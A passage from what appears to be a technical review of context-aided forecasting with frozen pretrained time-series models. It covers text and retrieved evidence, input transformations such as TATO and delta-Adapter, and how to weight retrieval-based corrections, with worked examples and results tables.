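| None | 0.341 | 0.357 | 0.484 |
| Correct context | 0.253 | 0.228 | 0.487 |
| Claims from Codex | 0.336 | 0.322 | 0.484 |
| Claims from four other agents | 0.566–0.649 | 0.421–0.548 | 0.481–0.484 |

Correct context lowered the error by 26% for Gemini and 36% for MoiraiAgent, while Aurora's accuracy hardly changed, whatever the text. Tang and colleagues also report that correct context roughly halves the error, but only for Gemini on a subset of the tasks.

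Claims from the four weaker agents raised Gemini's error by at least 66%. These agents recovered less than 5% of the relevant facts, and over 70% of the documents they cited were distractors. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, recovered 28% of the facts, and 58% of its citations were distractors. It ran on a different language model from the others, so its better results may not come from a better way of searching. All the agents cited false histories more than any other type of distractor. Codex cited 78% of the false histories, even though comparing them with the series would have exposed them.

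Relevant documents can also make forecasts worse. On the subset, Gemini forecast much worse with the full text of the supporting documents than with no text, even though none of them was a distractor. In one task, these documents ran to about 25,000 characters, but the facts that mattered fit in five short statements.

Summarising documents can lose details that a forecast needs. In one task, a house's electricity use jumped when it was occupied again after a renovation. The documents gave the hour of the jump and described the increase as permanent. Codex's summary left out the hour and described usage as rising, which implies a continuing climb rather than a single jump to a steady level.

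Tang and colleagues gave Codex's claims to Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. CRPS did not improve consistently with model size, at 0.311, 0.296 and 0.324 respectively on 225 tasks. Mean absolute error fell with size, from 0.453 to 0.415, so the largest model's central forecasts were slightly better, but it was probably too confident in them.

On the same 225 tasks, TiRex-2 had a CRPS of 0.296 without text, while MoiraiAgent had 0.315 with Codex's claims and 0.212 with the correct context. An engineer should therefore compare any system that reads text against a good numerical forecaster as well as against the same system without text.

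### Evidence written with the outcome in view

Some of the correct context includes information no one could have known in advance. For 80 of the tasks, Tang and colleagues hired experts and showed them a plot of both the history and the future. The experts explained one pattern from the history and one from the future, and wrote about the second in the future tense. In one task, the forecast of a raw material's price starts in 1998, and the text gives a low of $20 per pound in 1999 and a peak of about $80 by late 2001. An analyst in 1998 might have expected a recovery, but not those prices on those dates.

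Tang and colleagues tested the two kinds of explanation separately on these 80 tasks:

| Text supplied | Gemini | MoiraiAgent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.362 |
| Explanation of the history | 0.322 | 0.318 |
| Description of the forecast period | 0.293 | 0.260 |
| Original context, with both | 0.282 | 0.252 |

Context that explained the history lowered the error by 6% for Gemini and 12% for MoiraiAgent, while the full context lowered it by 18% and 30%. Real notices contain some information about the future, such as maintenance dates. Even with the right documents, the gain in practice probably lies between the two figures for each model.

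*Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) also generates text from known outcomes, and discards any text that makes a language model's forecast worse. A model trained on this data would rarely see misleading text and would have little chance to learn to discount it. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) instead pairs real time series with real text and adds safeguards against leaking future information.

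### Turning a known event into numbers

Liu and colleagues use the known future deliberately, to test whether a system that has been told what will happen can turn it into accurate numbers. They selected 10,000 forecasts that leading pretrained models had found difficult and described each outcome in two ways:

- Coarse effects cover the whole forecast period. They give its trend, its cycle, and its highest and lowest values.
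- Local effects each cover one change, usually with its start, end and size. The change can be a temporary excursion, a lasting shift in level or a change in the cycle.

Levels are on a scale where 0 is the lowest value in the history and 100 is the highest. If demand has ranged from 3,000 to 6,000 MW, a new level of 4,200 MW becomes 40.

The table shows the error relative to repeating the last season, which scores 1. Short forecasts cover 30 to 60 steps, medium ones 480 to 600, and long ones 720 to 900.

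| System | Effects supplied | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coarse | 0.601 | 0.992 | 1.009 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Local | 0.520 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Both | 0.417 | 0.727 | 0.782 |
| MoiraiAgent | None | 0.740 | 0.798 | 0.852 |
| MoiraiAgent | Coarse | 0.605 | 0.802 | 0.858 |
| MoiraiAgent | Local | 0.483 | 0.628 | 0.609 |
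| MoiraiAgent | Both | 0.398 | 0.623 | 0.603 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol was given both kinds of effect, its error fell by 51% on short forecasts, 32% on medium ones and 25% on long ones. Coarse effects helped little beyond short forecasts, because many paths over hundreds of steps can share the same trend and range. On their own, they made MoiraiAgent slightly worse on medium and long forecasts. MoiraiAgent had the lowest errors overall, but Liu and colleagues belong to the Salesforce team that develops the Moirai models.

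The benefit of local effects depended more on the type of change than on the length of the forecast. Local effects reduced the error by about two-thirds in forecasts with a level shift, by about 30% in those with an excursion, and by 6% to 9% in those with a change in the cycle. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's error from 1.070 to 1.119 on long forecasts with a change in the cycle. The factory closure lowers only the evening peaks, so it is closer to a change in the daily cycle than to a level shift.

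Descriptions of local effects also changed the forecast outside the intervals they covered. Overall, GPT-5.6 Sol's error outside those intervals fell by 10%, to 0.802, and MoiraiAgent's fell by 5%, to 0.652. On long forecasts, however, GPT-5.6 Sol's error outside the intervals rose from 1.062 to 1.101, even though it fell by almost half inside them.

Miscounting may explain part of this rise. GPT-5.6 Sol returned the correct number of values in only about 40% of medium and long forecasts, and Liu and colleagues cut or padded the rest. One extra value early in a forecast shifts every later value one step late. MoiraiAgent avoids this by editing a forecast that already has the right length. But its edits sometimes replaced normal fluctuations with flat stretches or straight lines, which can lower the average error while hiding the peaks a grid operator needs to see.

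### How text misleads when the data change

Real reports are less precise than these descriptions. *Aligned, Conflicting, or Unspecified?* (Wang, Nan and Li, 2026) paired weather, price and web-traffic series with text published before each forecast. Adding the text lowered the error of nine out of ten pretrained models when it stated the same direction as the recent trend, but of only four when it contradicted the trend, as notice of a coming break often does. Seven models still predicted the direction correctly more often with the contradicting text than without it.

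When the text conflicted with past data, the models erred mostly by revising their forecasts too much. In one case, temperatures in Paducah had been rising when the weather service forecast a sharp drop. Temperatures did fall, but a model can correctly predict cooling and still overestimate it. Across the cases with such conflicts, the largest revisions accounted for most of the added error. Capping the size of revisions gave four models lower errors than they had with uncapped revisions or without the text.

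If an event changes the outcome by d, the forecaster uses the text to adjust the forecast by e, and the forecast is otherwise correct, the error is |d − e| with the text and |d| without it. The text helps only if e has the same sign as d and is less than twice its size. If the closure lowers the evening peak by 400 MW and a language model subtracts 1,000 MW, the error is 600 MW, compared with 400 MW if the notice is ignored.

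A forecast that uses the wrong date can also be less accurate than one that ignores the event. If a one-day event is expected on Tuesday but happens on Thursday, a forecast that includes it is wrong on both days, while one that ignores it is wrong only on Thursday. A wrong date matters less when the change is lasting. If the factory closes three days late in a 14-day forecast, using the notice makes the forecast 400 MW too low for three evening peaks, whereas ignoring it makes the forecast 400 MW too high for eleven.

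A notice can also go out of date. If the owner cancels the closure but the engineer still has only the first notice, the forecast will be 400 MW too low every evening. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of outdated documents on a numerical forecast. Tang and colleagues count how often agents cite documents from the wrong period, but not how much these documents increase forecast error. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect or wrongly timed context made forecasts worse, but their test doesn't separate the two faults.

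The closest evidence comes from forecasting questions about events. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that giving language models all the accumulated news, instead of only the latest item, brought no consistent benefit and often made the direction of their updates agree less with that of human forecasters.

### Turning a notice into an adjustment

For an event without precedent, the engineer can let the frozen model make the plain forecast and use the notice to adjust it:

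1. Reduce the notice to a short record of what will change, where, when it starts and ends, and by how much. Also record when the notice became available. In an example from Chen and colleagues, information about a campaign running from 16 to 26 March was available on 2 March, so a forecast made on 5 March could use it.
2. Discard records about other places, variables or periods, and any that a later notice replaces. Check claims about the past against the series.
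3. Take the size from a measurement where possible. The factory's own meter is a better source for the 400 MW than a language model's guess.
4. Change only the affected hours, so the rest of the day keeps the shape of the plain forecast.
5. If the date or size is uncertain, make a forecast for each plausible value.

If a language model writes the forecast instead, the choice of text affects its accuracy. For weather reports that contradicted the trend, Wang and colleagues kept the passage about the process, such as an approaching front, and added only the stated size or timing of the temperature change. Six of the ten models had lower error with this combined text than with either original passage alone.

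The engineer also has to phase out the adjustment. Once the history includes evenings after the closure, the plain forecast already reflects part of the drop, so subtracting the full 400 MW would count that part twice.

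## Transforming the input before prediction

The context described so far is added to the recent history, but an engineer can also change the history itself before the model reads it. A pretrained model may forecast badly when new data differ from its training series in length, sampling rate or noise level. Retraining could fix this but isn't always allowed. *Adapt the Data, Not the Model* describes clinical models that become less accurate at a new hospital, where regulations often forbid changing a validated model. Its method, InputAdapter, trains a separate component that converts the new hospital's data into inputs the original model can use.

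A transformation τ turns the query x into a new series z = τ(x), and the frozen model forecasts from z. If τ changed the level or the units, the forecast has to be converted back:

ŷ = τ⁻¹(f(τ(x)))

Trimming old readings needs no such step. Smoothing has no exact inverse, because the detail it removed is gone.

| Operation | Effect on the input | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising | Subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation | Hides the absolute level and amplitude |
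| Trimming | Drops the oldest readings | Removes long cycles and rare events |
| Downsampling | Keeps, say, every second reading | Misses short peaks |
| Differencing | Replaces each reading with its change from the one before | Small errors add up when the changes are summed |
| Taking logarithms | Compresses large values | Can make the forecast average too low after conversion |
| Smoothing | Averages neighbouring readings | Flattens peaks and delays sudden changes |

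Converting the average of a logarithm back to the original units gives a number below the true average, which is easy to overlook. If the natural logarithm of next week's sales has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the converted number is the median of sales, and average sales are 13% higher. A shop that wants to stock for average sales but uses the converted number would order too little.

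### When normalisation helps and when it hides the signal

Reversible instance normalisation applies the first operation in the table to each window and undoes it afterwards:

z = (x − μ) / σ

ŷ = μ + σ f(z)

Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 already rescale their input in this way, so their forecasts adjust when a shift moves the whole window and the outcome together. For example, suppose a region's demand has a mean of 5,000 MW and a standard deviation of 500 MW, and both grow by 10%. A reading of 5,600 MW in the old window corresponds to 6,160 MW in the new one. Both rescale to 1.2, so the model receives the same input. A forecast of 0.8 then converts back to 5,400 MW for the old window and 5,940 MW for the new one.

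Now consider a water tank that fills by 2 percentage points an hour, with a pump that starts emptying it at 98%. One window runs from 40% to 50% and another from 86% to 96%:

| Window | Six hourly readings | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Half full | 40, 42, 44, 46, 48, 50 | −1.46, −0.88, −0.29, 0.29, 0.88, 1.46 |
| Nearly full | 86, 88, 90, 92, 94, 96 | −1.46, −0.88, −0.29, 0.29, 0.88, 1.46 |

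A model that continues the rise predicts 52, 54 and 56 for the half-full tank, which is correct. For the nearly full tank it predicts 98, 100 and 102, although the pump will start at 98 and the level will fall. Capping the forecast at 100 removes the impossible 102 but still misses the fall. A longer window helps if it includes an earlier pump start, because normalisation preserves differences in level within a window.

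Normalisation therefore adds to the cases, like the electricity customer studied by Berthelier and colleagues, in which matching windows have different futures.

A model can avoid this loss if its developers train it to use the removed values. The anomaly detector *AdaTrendLike* (2026) standardises its input and gives the network the mean and standard deviation as extra features. A user can't add such features to a frozen model that was trained without them.

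### How TATO searches for a transformation

Qiu, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt Data to Model*, automate the choice. Their method, TATO, combines nine operators. It can trim the history to between 480 and 1,344 steps, resample it, pad it to fit the model's segments, rescale it, difference it, take logarithms, replace outliers and smooth the result. The ninth operator limits the finished forecast to a range based on the quartiles of the original data. The search has five steps:

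1. Take up to 500 past windows with known outcomes from the training data. Add altered copies, such as flipped, stretched, noisy or shifted versions, to imitate conditions that the training period lacked.
2. Choose a setting for each operator and one of three permitted orders.
3. Transform the windows, run the frozen model, convert its forecasts back and measure the errors. A search algorithm uses the results to propose the next candidate, up to a limit of 500.
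4. Keep only candidates that rank near the top on every chosen combination of error measures, with the altered copies included.
5. Rank the remaining candidates on the unaltered windows, with the most weight on MSE, and use the winner for all later forecasts.

The search needs only forecasts from the model, so it works even when the user can't inspect the model. It also needs past outcomes from the target data, although Xie and colleagues list context transformation as requiring no target data.

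Qiu and colleagues give three examples of the benefits. Moirai's noisy forecasts became steadier with a longer, downsampled history. Timer, another pretrained forecaster, treated outliers as a repeating pattern until interpolated values replaced them. Chronos's forecasts drifted back towards the average of the input, but followed the trend once the input was differenced.

The main tests cover six pretrained models (two versions of Timer, three sizes of Moirai and Chronos-tiny) on one series from each of eight datasets, with forecasts of 24 to 192 steps. TATO lowered the MSE by 13.6% on average and the mean absolute error by 8.1%. The MSE rose in nine of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, by as much as 22.5% for one version of Timer on Weather. The last two columns below show the lowest MSE that any of the six models reached:

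| Dataset | Average change in MSE | Best model, unchanged input | Best model with TATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | −3.4% | 0.410 | 0.390 |
| ETTh2 | −6.4% | 0.326 | 0.320 |
| ETTm1 | −15.9% | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| ETTm2 | −23.7% | 0.297 | 0.228 |
| Electricity | −16.1% | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Exchange | −35.1% | 0.245 | 0.253 |
| Traffic | −12.4% | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Weather | −1.5% | 0.493 | 0.494 |

Much of the average gain comes from models that had been forecasting badly. On Exchange, TATO cut the MSE of one version of Timer from 0.832 to 0.288, but it made the largest Moirai, which already had an MSE of 0.245, 7.5% worse. If we compare only the best model for each dataset, with and without TATO, the average MSE falls by about 5%. This comparison relies on picking the best models in hindsight, but it suggests that switching to a better model can achieve much of what TATO does. The main exception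 is ETTm2, where TATO improved on even the best model by 23%.

The unchanged models always received 672 steps of history, whereas TATO could choose the length. Removing the trimming operator substantially reduced the gain, so an engineer who has already tested several window lengths will probably gain less from the rest of the search. Removing the rescaling operator also reduced the gain substantially, but Qiu and colleagues did not test Chronos-2 or TimesFM 2.5, whose own rescaling would cancel TATO's.

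With 100 windows, searching 500 candidate transformations took 77 seconds for Timer and almost ten minutes for Chronos-tiny. The chosen transformation added less than 3 milliseconds to a single forecast.

### Small learned adjustments

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Forecast After the Forecast*, train a small network to adjust the input instead of choosing from a list of operations. Their δ-Adapter can also correct the output, but the input side works as follows:

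1. The network A reads the window and produces a number between −1 and 1 for each reading.
2. The method multiplies these numbers by a small constant δ and adds them to the window, giving z = x + δA(x).
3. The frozen model forecasts from z.
4. During training, the forecast error determines how to change A's parameters, while the model's own parameters stay fixed.

Liang and colleagues use δ = 0.1 for most datasets and 0.01 for the electricity-transformer data. If demand is standardised and its standard deviation is 500 MW, δ = 0.1 limits the change in each reading to 50 MW. Training the transformation usually requires access to the model's internals, because it involves tracing how each change to the input affects the forecast.

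To see when a small step helps, let r be the outcome minus the plain forecast, and let s be the change in the forecast per unit of δ. For small steps, the new error is approximately r − δs. The expected squared error falls if r and s tend to have the same sign and

0 < δ < 2E[rs] / E[s²]

Suppose the plain forecast is always 40 MW too low and s is 100 MW. With δ = 0.1, the adjustment adds 10 MW and reduces the error to 30 MW. If the plain forecast is 20 MW too high in a new regime, the same adjustment increases the error to 30 MW. The small step limits both the gain and the harm to 10 MW.

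However, a limit on the input doesn't directly limit the forecast. Liang and colleagues prove that the forecast changes by at most

δK√n

where n is the number of input values and K is the most the forecast can change per unit of change in the input. K is hard to determine for a large network and may be high. An engineer can instead measure the difference between f(z) and f(x) on past windows and set a limit on that.

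The tests on pretrained models used Sundial and TTM, a smaller forecaster. The table shows MSE:

| Dataset | Sundial alone | With input adjustment | TTM alone | With input adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.427 | 0.334 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| Traffic | 0.237 | 0.220 | 0.517 | 0.492 |
| Exchange | 0.249 | 0.241 | 0.094 | 0.090 |
| ETTm1 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.338 | 0.329 |
| ETTm2 | 0.348 | 0.201 | 0.177 | 0.174 |

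Outside the Weather dataset, TTM's gains are between 2% and 7%, and Sundial's are between 3% and 42%. On Weather, Liang and colleagues report a gain of about 1% for TTM and 96% for Sundial. However, Sundial's errors on Weather without the adjustment are identical to those for Electricity. This looks like a copying mistake, so the 96% figure is unreliable.

The adapter was trained on each target dataset, which gives it an advantage over the unchanged models. Liang and colleagues also tested the input adjustment with five forecasters that were not pretrained, on eight datasets. The adjustment lowered the error in 39 of the 40 combinations and raised it by 3% in the other. Increasing δ to 0.2 made the gains smaller or less consistent.

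Other learned transformations change more of the input. *AdaPTS* (2025) converts several related series into new ones that a frozen single-series model can forecast, then uses a decoder to convert the forecasts back. The final forecasts depend on both the decoder and the model, so the engineer should check both on recent data.

### What a transformation can remove

Smoothing works badly when the noise and the signal have similar durations. Suppose the evening peak lasts two hours, or four half-hourly readings, and stands 600 MW above the demand around it. An average over 12 readings reduces that height to 200 MW. Given this input, the model is likely to forecast a low peak too. In TATO's tests, leaving out the smoothing operator raised the average gain but lowered the median gain, so smoothing seems to have helped in typical cases but reduced some larger gains.

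Differencing removes the level of a series. Summing the forecast changes restores it but also adds up their errors. If every forecast change is too high by 0.001, the forecast is too high by 0.72 after 720 steps. This accumulation could explain why TATO raised the mean squared error by 26% when it was used with a version of Timer to forecast exchange rates 720 steps ahead. TATO also lowered the mean absolute error by 5% in that test, which suggests that the increase came from a few very large errors.

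Stationarisation is excessive when it removes changes in level or spread that carry information. Zhou and colleagues cite a warning from the paper on TimeBridge, a forecasting model, that aggressive stationarisation may erase long-term structure shared by several series. Non-stationary Transformers and SAN try to preserve informative changes while normalising the data. All three methods train a model for each dataset, so they don't show how much a frozen pretrained model loses.

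The problem also affects anomaly detection. According to Xie and colleagues, *Complexity- and Statistics-Guided Anomaly Detection in Time Series Foundation Models* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as one of two main failures of pretrained detectors that reconstruct their input. For example, a worn bearing might double the size of a motor's vibrations without changing their shape. After normalisation, the window looks like a healthy one, so the detector reconstructs it well and misses the fault. Kim and colleagues restore the lost statistics when they calculate the anomaly score, and report better detection. A simpler version is to raise an alarm when a window's mean or standard deviation is far outside its usual range.

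A transformation can also work well in the period used to choose it and fail later. Suppose a search uses spring data in which the middle half of demand readings lies between 4,700 and 5,300 MW. One of TATO's settings extends this range by its own width on each side and limits forecasts to the result, 4,100 to 5,900 MW. In spring, the limit only removes bad forecasts. During the first summer heatwave, it cuts a correct forecast of 6,300 MW to 5,900 MW if the recent window still has the spring quartiles.

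TATO's altered copies are meant to protect against such changes, but they can represent only the kinds its developers thought of. Qiu and colleagues suggest that shifts in the data may explain the remaining failures, but they did not test this. On the two datasets with 15-minute readings, the test data began about four months after the training data ended. TATO still lowered the average MSE by 16% and 24%, so some transformations remain useful for months.

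### Keeping a way back

The engineer should always make the plain forecast alongside the transformed one, to compare their errors on the same dates and be able to switch back at once. Suppose the transformed forecast's error was 10 MW lower on average over the last 30 days, and the daily differences in error had a standard deviation of 60 MW. If the days are roughly independent, the standard error is 60/√30, or about 11 MW, so the gain could easily be chance, and the plain forecast is the safer choice until the evidence is stronger.

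Averaging predictions over several input transformations avoids relying on a single one. *TimEE* (2026), a pretrained model that classifies time series, averages its predictions over four versions of each input, using interpolation and differencing separately and together. In forecasting, the engineer must convert each prediction back to the original units before averaging.

The search for a transformation takes only minutes, so it can be repeated on recent data, but recent data may be scarce. In TATO's tests, the gain was 4.6% with 50 windows and 8.8% with 500. Taking 500 overlapping windows from half-hourly data doesn't make up for the scarcity, because their starting points span only ten days. Soon after a regime change, comparing a few simple candidates, such as the unchanged input, a shorter history and a differenced series, is therefore better than searching hundreds of combinations.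 The small network in δ-Adapter can also keep training on new outcomes, which Liang and colleagues found more accurate than training it once.

*Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) combines the frozen model's forecast with that of a small model trained on the incoming data, and keeps adjusting the weight of each based on recent outcomes. An engineer could combine the forecasts from the original and transformed inputs in the same way, so that a transformation gradually loses influence if it stops working.

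## Setting how far the prediction relies on the context

An engineer can combine a plain forecast with a second forecast based on the context. The correction weight sets where the final forecast lies between the two. A weight of 0 keeps the plain forecast, and a weight of 1 replaces it with the second.

### The weight with the lowest error

Let f be the plain forecast, r the context forecast and y the outcome. Some retrieval methods calculate r directly from past cases. If the context enters the model's input instead, as covariates do, the engineer can run the frozen model with and without it and use the first result as r. Define

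e = y − f

d = r − f

Here e is the error of the plain forecast and d is the correction that the context suggests. With a weight of w, the final forecast is f + wd and its mean squared error is

mean(e²) − 2w · mean(e·d) + w² · mean(d²)

This is lowest at

w* = mean(e·d) / mean(d²)

which is the classical formula for combining two forecasts. At w*, the error is lower than that of the plain forecast by mean(e·d)² / mean(d²).

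Suppose mean(e²) = 1, mean(d²) = 0.5 and mean(e·d) = 0.2. The best weight is then 0.4, which lowers the error by 0.2² / 0.5 = 0.08, or 8%. The context forecast therefore helps, even though on its own it has an error of 1 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.1 and is less accurate than the plain forecast.

Making the context forecast more accurate doesn't necessarily make it useful. If it nearly repeats the plain forecast, with mean(d²) = 0.05 and mean(e·d) = 0, its error is only 1.05, but the best weight is 0. The correction helps only if it tends to raise the plain forecast when that forecast is too low and lower it when it is too high.

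*FreshCast* measures this alignment as mean(e·d) / mean(e²) and calls it complementarity. Complementarity on validation data had a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.73 with the later reduction in error, depending on the input length. The similarity between the query and the retrieved cases had a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.23 with that reduction.

Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Which Histories Matter for Time Series Forecasting?*, found that better retrieval may not improve forecasts. They trained a search to find cases that continue the way the query does. On ETTh1, the continuations it retrieved were 26% to 35% closer to the real one, in squared distance, than those found by correlation. Yet adding these cases to five frozen forecasters, none of them pretrained, raised the error on ETTh1 in 14 of 20 combinations of forecaster and forecast length.

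### When a fixed weight becomes harmful

Using a weight of w changes the error, relative to the plain forecast, by

mean(d²) · w · (w − 2w*)

A positive weight is therefore harmful when it exceeds twice the current optimum. If the optimum is zero or negative, any positive weight is harmful.

In the example, suppose a shift lowers mean(e·d) from 0.2 to 0.05 and leaves the other two averages unchanged. The best weight falls from 0.4 to 0.1:

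| Weight | Error before the shift | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.965 | 0.995 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.40 |

Keeping the weight at 0.4 after the shift makes the error 4% higher than with no context. A weight of 0.2 would have kept three quarters of the original gain before the shift and matched the no-context error after it.

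The worst result in the *FreshCast* experiments follows this rule. It came from CMoS, a forecaster trained on each dataset, on ETTh2. The validation data gave a weight of 0.87, but the best weight in the test period was 0.24. Because 0.87 is more than twice 0.24, the correction raised the error by 3.0%, even though the store was up to date. CMoS had been less accurate than the retrieval forecast on the validation data but was more accurate on the test data.

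Most of FreshCast's weights were too high with a static store because the stored cases keep ageing after the engineer sets the weight. With a streaming store, the weights tended to be too low, averaging 0.49 to 0.62, while the optimal weights averaged 0.60 to 0.78.

The margin for error in the weight is smallest when the context adds little. If the optimal weight is 0.4, the weight used can be 0.4 too high before it does harm, but that margin shrinks to 0.05 when the optimal weight is 0.05. With 96 input steps, FreshCast's weight did harm in 16.9% of the cases with complementarity between 0 and 0.05, and in 1.7% of those above 0.3.

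### Why the gain shrinks when the model sees a full cycle

A model given only three hours of a daily cycle can't distinguish a morning rise from an evening one, so its errors contain much of the cycle. A correction based on a past day also contains the cycle, so it aligns with the errors and mean(e·d) is large. Once the input covers a full day, the model can predict the cycle without the correction, which leaves little error for the same correction to remove.

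*When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six forecasters trained on each dataset. On ETTm1, which has 96 readings a day, their average MSE was 0.834 with 12 input steps, while repeating the last complete day gave 0.427. With 96 input steps, however, the forecasters reached 0.332 without retrieval.

The researchers also built a simple retrieval method and tested it while lengthening the input from 12 to 96 steps. With 12 steps, the method helped on five of seven datasets, but on all five the gain disappeared or turned into a loss before the input reached 96 steps. In 1,656 runs on artificial series, the input length at which retrieval stopped helping depended much more on the length of the series' cycle than on how far ahead the model forecast.

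*FreshCast* reports a similar result for GTR, a method that looks up a learned pattern by position in the cycle. Lengthening the input from 96 to 720 steps reduced GTR's average gain from 3.8% to 0.7%. On Electricity, where the main cycle is a week, the gain fell from 11.8% to 1.7%.

The weight therefore matters more when the input is long. With 96 input steps, FreshCast's retrieval forecast alone lowered the error by 13.4%, almost as much as the weighted combination (14.0%). With 720 steps, the retrieval forecast alone lowered the error by 3.6% and the combination by 5.7%, and the retrieval forecast was worse than the plain forecast in 66 of 252 settings. Using Chronos-2 with thousands of input steps is closer to the 720-step case.

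### Which outcomes to fit the weight on

A model usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so it seems to need little correction there, and a weight fitted on that data tends to be too low. In the *FreshCast* experiments with 720 input steps and a streaming store, when the forecaster had fitted its training data more closely, weights fitted on training data were about half as large as those fitted on validation data. For iTransformer, using the weights from training data reduced the average gain from 8.7% to 5.6%.

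If the store is static, fitting the weight on the training data can set it too high. The newest stored cases were still recent during the training period, so the weight reflects how useful they were then. With 96 input steps, a static store with a fitted weight raised the error of three forecasters by about 13%.

Engineers often can't tell which data a pretrained predictor's developers used. *FreshCast* notes, for example, that Chronos-Bolt may have been trained on the Electricity dataset before being tested on it. So it is safest to fit the weight on outcomes recorded after the model's release.

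A few weeks of outcomes give only a rough estimate. In the example, the standard error of w* from n independent outcomes is about

√(0.92 / (0.5n))

where 0.92 is the error that remains at the best weight. With 30 days, the estimate is 0.4 give or take 0.25. FreshCast reduces this uncertainty by estimating one weight from all the series in a dataset, although a single series may need a different one.

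### Learned mixing in TS-RAG and Cross-RAG

A single weight treats every query alike. Other methods train a network to decide how much each retrieved case should count for each query. In *TS-RAG* (2025), published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Ning, Pan and colleagues do this inside a frozen model:

1. An encoder turns the query into an embedding, and the search returns the ten stored cases with the closest embeddings.
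2. A small network converts each case's continuation into a vector of the same size as the frozen model's internal representation of the query.
3. An attention layer passes information among these eleven vectors.
4. A scoring network gives each vector a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
5. The method adds the weighted average to the model's own representation, and the frozen output layer turns the sum into a forecast.

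Ning and colleagues call the trained part the adaptive retrieval mixer. They trained it on a broad collection of series and then applied it to seven other datasets without further training. The average MSE was 0.201 for Chronos-Bolt alone, 0.198 with a simple gate that blends the two forecasts, and 0.194 with the mixer.

Those results use a store built from each test dataset's own training data. Ning and colleagues also tried other stores on four of the datasets. The table shows MSE:

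| Source of the stored cases | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.362 | 0.252 | 0.311 | 0.149 |
| Same dataset | 0.356 | 0.245 | 0.291 | 0.147 |
| Related dataset with a different distribution | 0.359 | 0.245 | 0.299 | 0.150 |
| Mixture of domains | 0.356 | 0.243 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| Another domain | 0.360 | 0.247 | 0.305 | 0.150 |

On average, retrieval helped with every store, as Ning and colleagues conclude, but on ETTm2 every store except the dataset's own raised the error, by 0.6% to 1.7%. These increases are small, but a mixer that could ignore unhelpful cases would have avoided them. The test also varies the source of the cases but not their period, so it doesn't show what happens when the cases come from the right dataset but the data have since entered a new regime.

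*Align-RAG* (2026), another method for Chronos-Bolt, did better with cases from elsewhere. It lowered the MSE on all four of these datasets by 1.2% to 5.4% using a store of cases from a different electricity-transformer dataset. A store from the same dataset still lowered it more on three of the four.

TS-RAG can't exactly reproduce the plain forecast, because step 5 always adds the weighted average to the model's own representation. Even if the query's own vector received all the weight, the attention layer would already have mixed information from the cases into that vector.

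TS-RAG's mixer uses only the continuations of the retrieved cases. *Cross-RAG* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses the windows that preceded them. Its attention layer compares the query with each stored window and gives more weight to the continuations of the closest ones. A second layer summarises all the continuations without using the query. The final representation is 70% the first layer's result, which includes the query's own representation, and 30% the summary.

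Across the same seven datasets, Cross-RAG's average MSE was 0.191, compared with 0.201 for Chronos-Bolt alone and 0.197 for TS-RAG. Its mean absolute error was almost the same as Chronos-Bolt's (0.252 compared with 0.253), so most of the benefit came from avoiding large misses. Retrieving more cases did not hurt Cross-RAG, whose MSE fell from 0.194 with two cases to 0.193 with 14, while TS-RAG's went up and down.

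Cross-RAG can't fall back to the plain forecast either, because the summary always gets a 30% share, however poor the cases are. The attention weights are also relative, so the least bad case gets the most weight even when all the cases are bad. After the factory closure, last year's weeks could match the query's shape closely, and the method would treat them as relevant.

### Lowering the weight or correcting the selection

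Reducing the influence of the context limits the harm it can do. Choi and colleagues compared a fixed context weight of 0.1 with one chosen on validation data from seven values between 0 and 0.2. Across 120 combinations of dataset, forecaster and forecast length, the fixed weight raised the error in 41. The chosen weight raised it in 26 and was exactly 0 in 15, which left the plain forecast unchanged. Each approach lowered the error in 79 combinations, but the average gain was 1.41% with the chosen weight and 0.97% with the fixed one.

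The case against relying on a low weight is that it shrinks good corrections along with bad ones. Suppose the context supplies exactly the right correction on half of all days. On the other half, its correction is just as large but unrelated to the model's error. With mean(e²) = 1, the best single weight is 0.5:

| Method | Error on good days | Error on bad days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
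| Weight of 0.5 every day | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Weight of 1 on good days, 0 on bad days | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The single weight achieves only half of the possible gain and still makes the bad days worse. Limiting the weight can also reduce the gain. Choi and colleagues' method chose the maximum allowed weight, 0.2, in 59 of the 120 combinations, so a higher limit might have helped in some of them.

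A low weight also does not correct a bad selection of context. In the factory example, where the evening peak was 5,000 MW, a weight of 0.1 on the old weeks gives 5,085 MW. That is better than the 5,225 MW from a weight of 0.5 but worse than the plain forecast of 5,050 MW. Excluding the weeks from before the closure removes the cause of this error. In *FreshCast*, an untrained rule for combining cases from a current store beat the full method with a static store, even though both used weights from validation data.

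The weight is still needed even with better selection. Choi and colleagues' search found much better cases on ETTh1, but the forecasts still got worse on average. The engineer should correct the store and the search before fitting the weight, because every change to the selection also changes r and the best weight.

### Confidence and abstention for each query

The last row of the table above requires knowing in advance which days are good. *FreshCast* leaves this problem open and gives no guarantee for individual forecasts. Its weight can be 0 for a whole dataset at a given forecast length, but it can't change for one unusual evening.

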